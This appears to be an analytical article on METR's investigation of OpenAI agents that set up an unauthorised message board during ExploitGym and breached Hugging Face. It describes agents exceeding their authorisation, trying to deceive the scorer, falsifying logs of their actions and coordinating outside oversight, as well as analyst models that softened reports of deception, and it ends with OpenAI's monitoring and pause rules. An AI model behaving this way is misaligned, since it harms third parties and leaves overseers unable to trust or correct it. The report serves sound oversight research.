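The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from the moments when an agent happened to see a clock. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260, step 220 probably took place at about 14:10. To check the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The check slightly overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together, which makes the hidden ones easier to estimate.

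### A hundred messages to test for gaps

An investigator who receives a set of transcripts needs to know how much is missing. On its first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check this set for gaps, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could find the author of only three of those.

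OpenAI searched again and found six, so some of the gaps came from the search rather than the collection. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. METR had been studying the attack using roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

This led OpenAI to supply a further set of 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, chosen by a simple search for the board's location. The team already had some of these, and the combined collection came to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author, but found no author for the remaining one.

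With a sample of 100, a count of 93 is compatible with a true figure between 86% and 97%, and a count of 99 with a true figure above about 94.5%. METR says that the agents in its collection wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, which is a slightly stronger claim than this sample alone supports.

Sampling by message also favours agents that post often. An agent that wrote 500 messages is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that wrote a single message, and an agent that only read the board can't appear. The search for the board's location should have found these readers too, but the 100 messages can't confirm that. The sample also leaves out communication that some agents carried on through other parts of the cache or outside services, which the investigators believe was a small minority of the traffic.

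### What the agents wrote before acting

A model of this kind writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before it acts. When two agents do the same thing, their chains of thought can show whether one copied the other or each had the idea independently.

The mailboxes on the board are a good example. At 21:13 UTC on 9 July, an agent created a directory where others could leave messages for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent did much the same. METR believes that the second agent had the idea independently. Its reasoning was about how crowded the main list had become and whether to introduce a new convention. From the times alone, the idea would seem to have spread from one agent to the other.

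About eight hours later, another agent set up an inbox. Within seven minutes, yet another agent had inspected it and written that it would adopt "this new convention". This is a documented case of one agent picking up a practice from another. All of these events would have looked alike in the wiki's edit log.

The agents' recorded reasoning also suggests that they attacked Hugging Face more often to learn about or get access to the scorer, the program that would mark their work, than to find solutions. An outsider who saw only that they downloaded private datasets would naturally assume that they wanted the test answers. An AI classifier read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and could give each agent several motives. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 wanted to help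 their peers. When asked for a single main motive, the classifier chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

The investigators hadn't checked these classifications closely, and 97 and 89 are too similar to settle the question. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers to all their tasks, yet they kept looking for ways to deceive the scorer for days. This would be very hard to understand without their recorded reasoning, which shows they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have submitted the answers at once and passed.

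The records also show that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, which a fault or a misread instruction wouldn't explain. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A reasoning record can still be wrong about what happened. The agent that started the main board wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently unaware that most of them had found it through its own posts. A model may also leave important information out of its reasoning. The investigators searched for agents that planned to doctor their reasoning and found none, although many agents wanted to doctor the record of their actions. OpenAI tries to avoid training on what models write in their reasoning, which should give the models less incentive to disguise it.

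### Falsified records and unreliable analysts

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified entries, in which the log differs from what the agent did. All the ones METR found were small tests and easy to spot. This is only partly reassuring, because more skilful forgeries would be harder to find, and the search missed at least one falsification that the team already knew about. But the investigators found no half-successful attempts at concealment, and they would expect some if agents had been getting much better at it.

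Gaps in the transcripts are more common than forgeries. Most lack some activity, often because the machine running the agent had been reset to an earlier state, which also erased part of the agent's memory. One agent noticed messages from itself that it couldn't remember sending. An unknown number of transcripts also end too early. Many important agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, so the records don't show how they would have finished their tasks.

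The way OpenAI picked the transcripts limits the conclusions as well. The first set came from a search for signs of the attack, which agents that had refused to take part would rarely match. The later search fixed this for agents on the board but left out all other agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and probably no more than about 6% of them were on the board. METR found that over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, but that figure can't be applied to agents that never found the board.

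The weakest part of the investigation is the reading of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the work to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One of these analysts overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deception. A second analyst, asked to review the summary, thought the first might have been too harsh.

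All the main analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. Reid and colleagues warn that similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between analysts is weaker evidence than it seems. The investigators also say they can't rule out deliberate deception by the analysts. The most vulnerable findings depend on judging tone or intention across hundreds of transcripts, such as the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people. Tracing messages to their authors is safer, because anyone with access can check a match.

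Few people have access, however. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 passages of reasoning word for word, and the others appear as paraphrases.

### Was it a trained disposition?

OpenAI's rebuilding of the cache on 6 July erased every message, which made it an unplanned test of where the behaviour was stored. If the agents had depended entirely on what earlier ones had written there, messaging should have stopped, at least for a while, but new agents were exchanging messages within about a day of the restart on 7 July. They used a new method, and the agent that set up the main board didn't know that others had started a different board several hours earlier.

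So the tendency to look for other agents must have come from the model, its instructions or the situation, not from the old messages. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the company's models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and the wiki fits this pattern. The behaviour therefore meets the tests of persistence and recurrence better than anything on Moltbook.

The strongest competing explanation is the situation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. For each task, the odds of coming up can be compared like this:

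(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work, and an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early.

A trigger doesn't rule out learning, because learned behaviour should recur when its conditions do. It is harder to tell whether any capable model would have done the same with an impossible task and a shared cache. METR mentions reports of similar boards among other companies' agents, which could mean that several companies' training has produced the same habit, or that a message board is a fairly obvious thing for a capable agent to try. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Outsiders can't tell which model's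 agents were more likely to join without knowing how many of each started the test.

Answering this requires the training history, which the investigators didn't have. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had earlier proposed that independent investigations after such incidents cover both questions, as well as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also couldn't run new experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

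OpenAI's own report, published at the same time, fills some of the gap. Its staff reviewed the reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the research model. As training went on, agents tried more often to probe forbidden parts of the system. Unauthorised messaging stayed at about the same rate overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. In some cases the training rewarded agents that got results by forbidden means. OpenAI thinks the messaging grew out of exercises in which agents had an approved tool for working together and did better by using it.

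This is the most direct evidence of learning in the case, but it is confounded because the research model was being trained while the unauthorised board of May and June was filling up. A fuller board gave agents more to read and more reason to reply, so serious messaging could have risen even if the model's weights had stayed the same. As with the wiki, OpenAI could separate the effect of training from that of the fuller board by testing an early and a late copy of the model, here with impossible tasks and an empty cache, but its report doesn't describe such a test.

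A tendency in the weights may also rarely show under different instructions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model was less than a hundredth as likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when it had the system prompt and harness that customers get. Those experiments didn't measure messaging.

The research model seems to have learned to seek forbidden routes, including help from other agents, when it was stuck. The tendency returned in a new form after a complete wipe, and OpenAI has identified training that rewarded it. It is much less certain how far the tendency would appear with other instructions or solvable tasks.

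During the July campaign, agents developed the mailboxes, the division of labour and most of the shared techniques on the board within a few days, and later agents could learn them by reading it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found and used material that earlier agents had left in the cache. That knowledge was in the shared environment, so deleting the research model wouldn't have removed it.

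### When in doubt, pause

OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, where these agents had been working. The monitors check for signs such as deception or attempts to get around safeguards, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, pausing would have been the default on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

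OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI tested them on an incident it already understood, and it doesn't say how often they raise false alarms. If they checked 50,000 runs a day and wrongly paged someone about one in 10,000, the team would get five false alarms a day, which it could probably investigate properly. At one in 1,000, it would get 50 a day, or one every 29 minutes, and the next page would usually arrive before the time allowed for the last one had run out.
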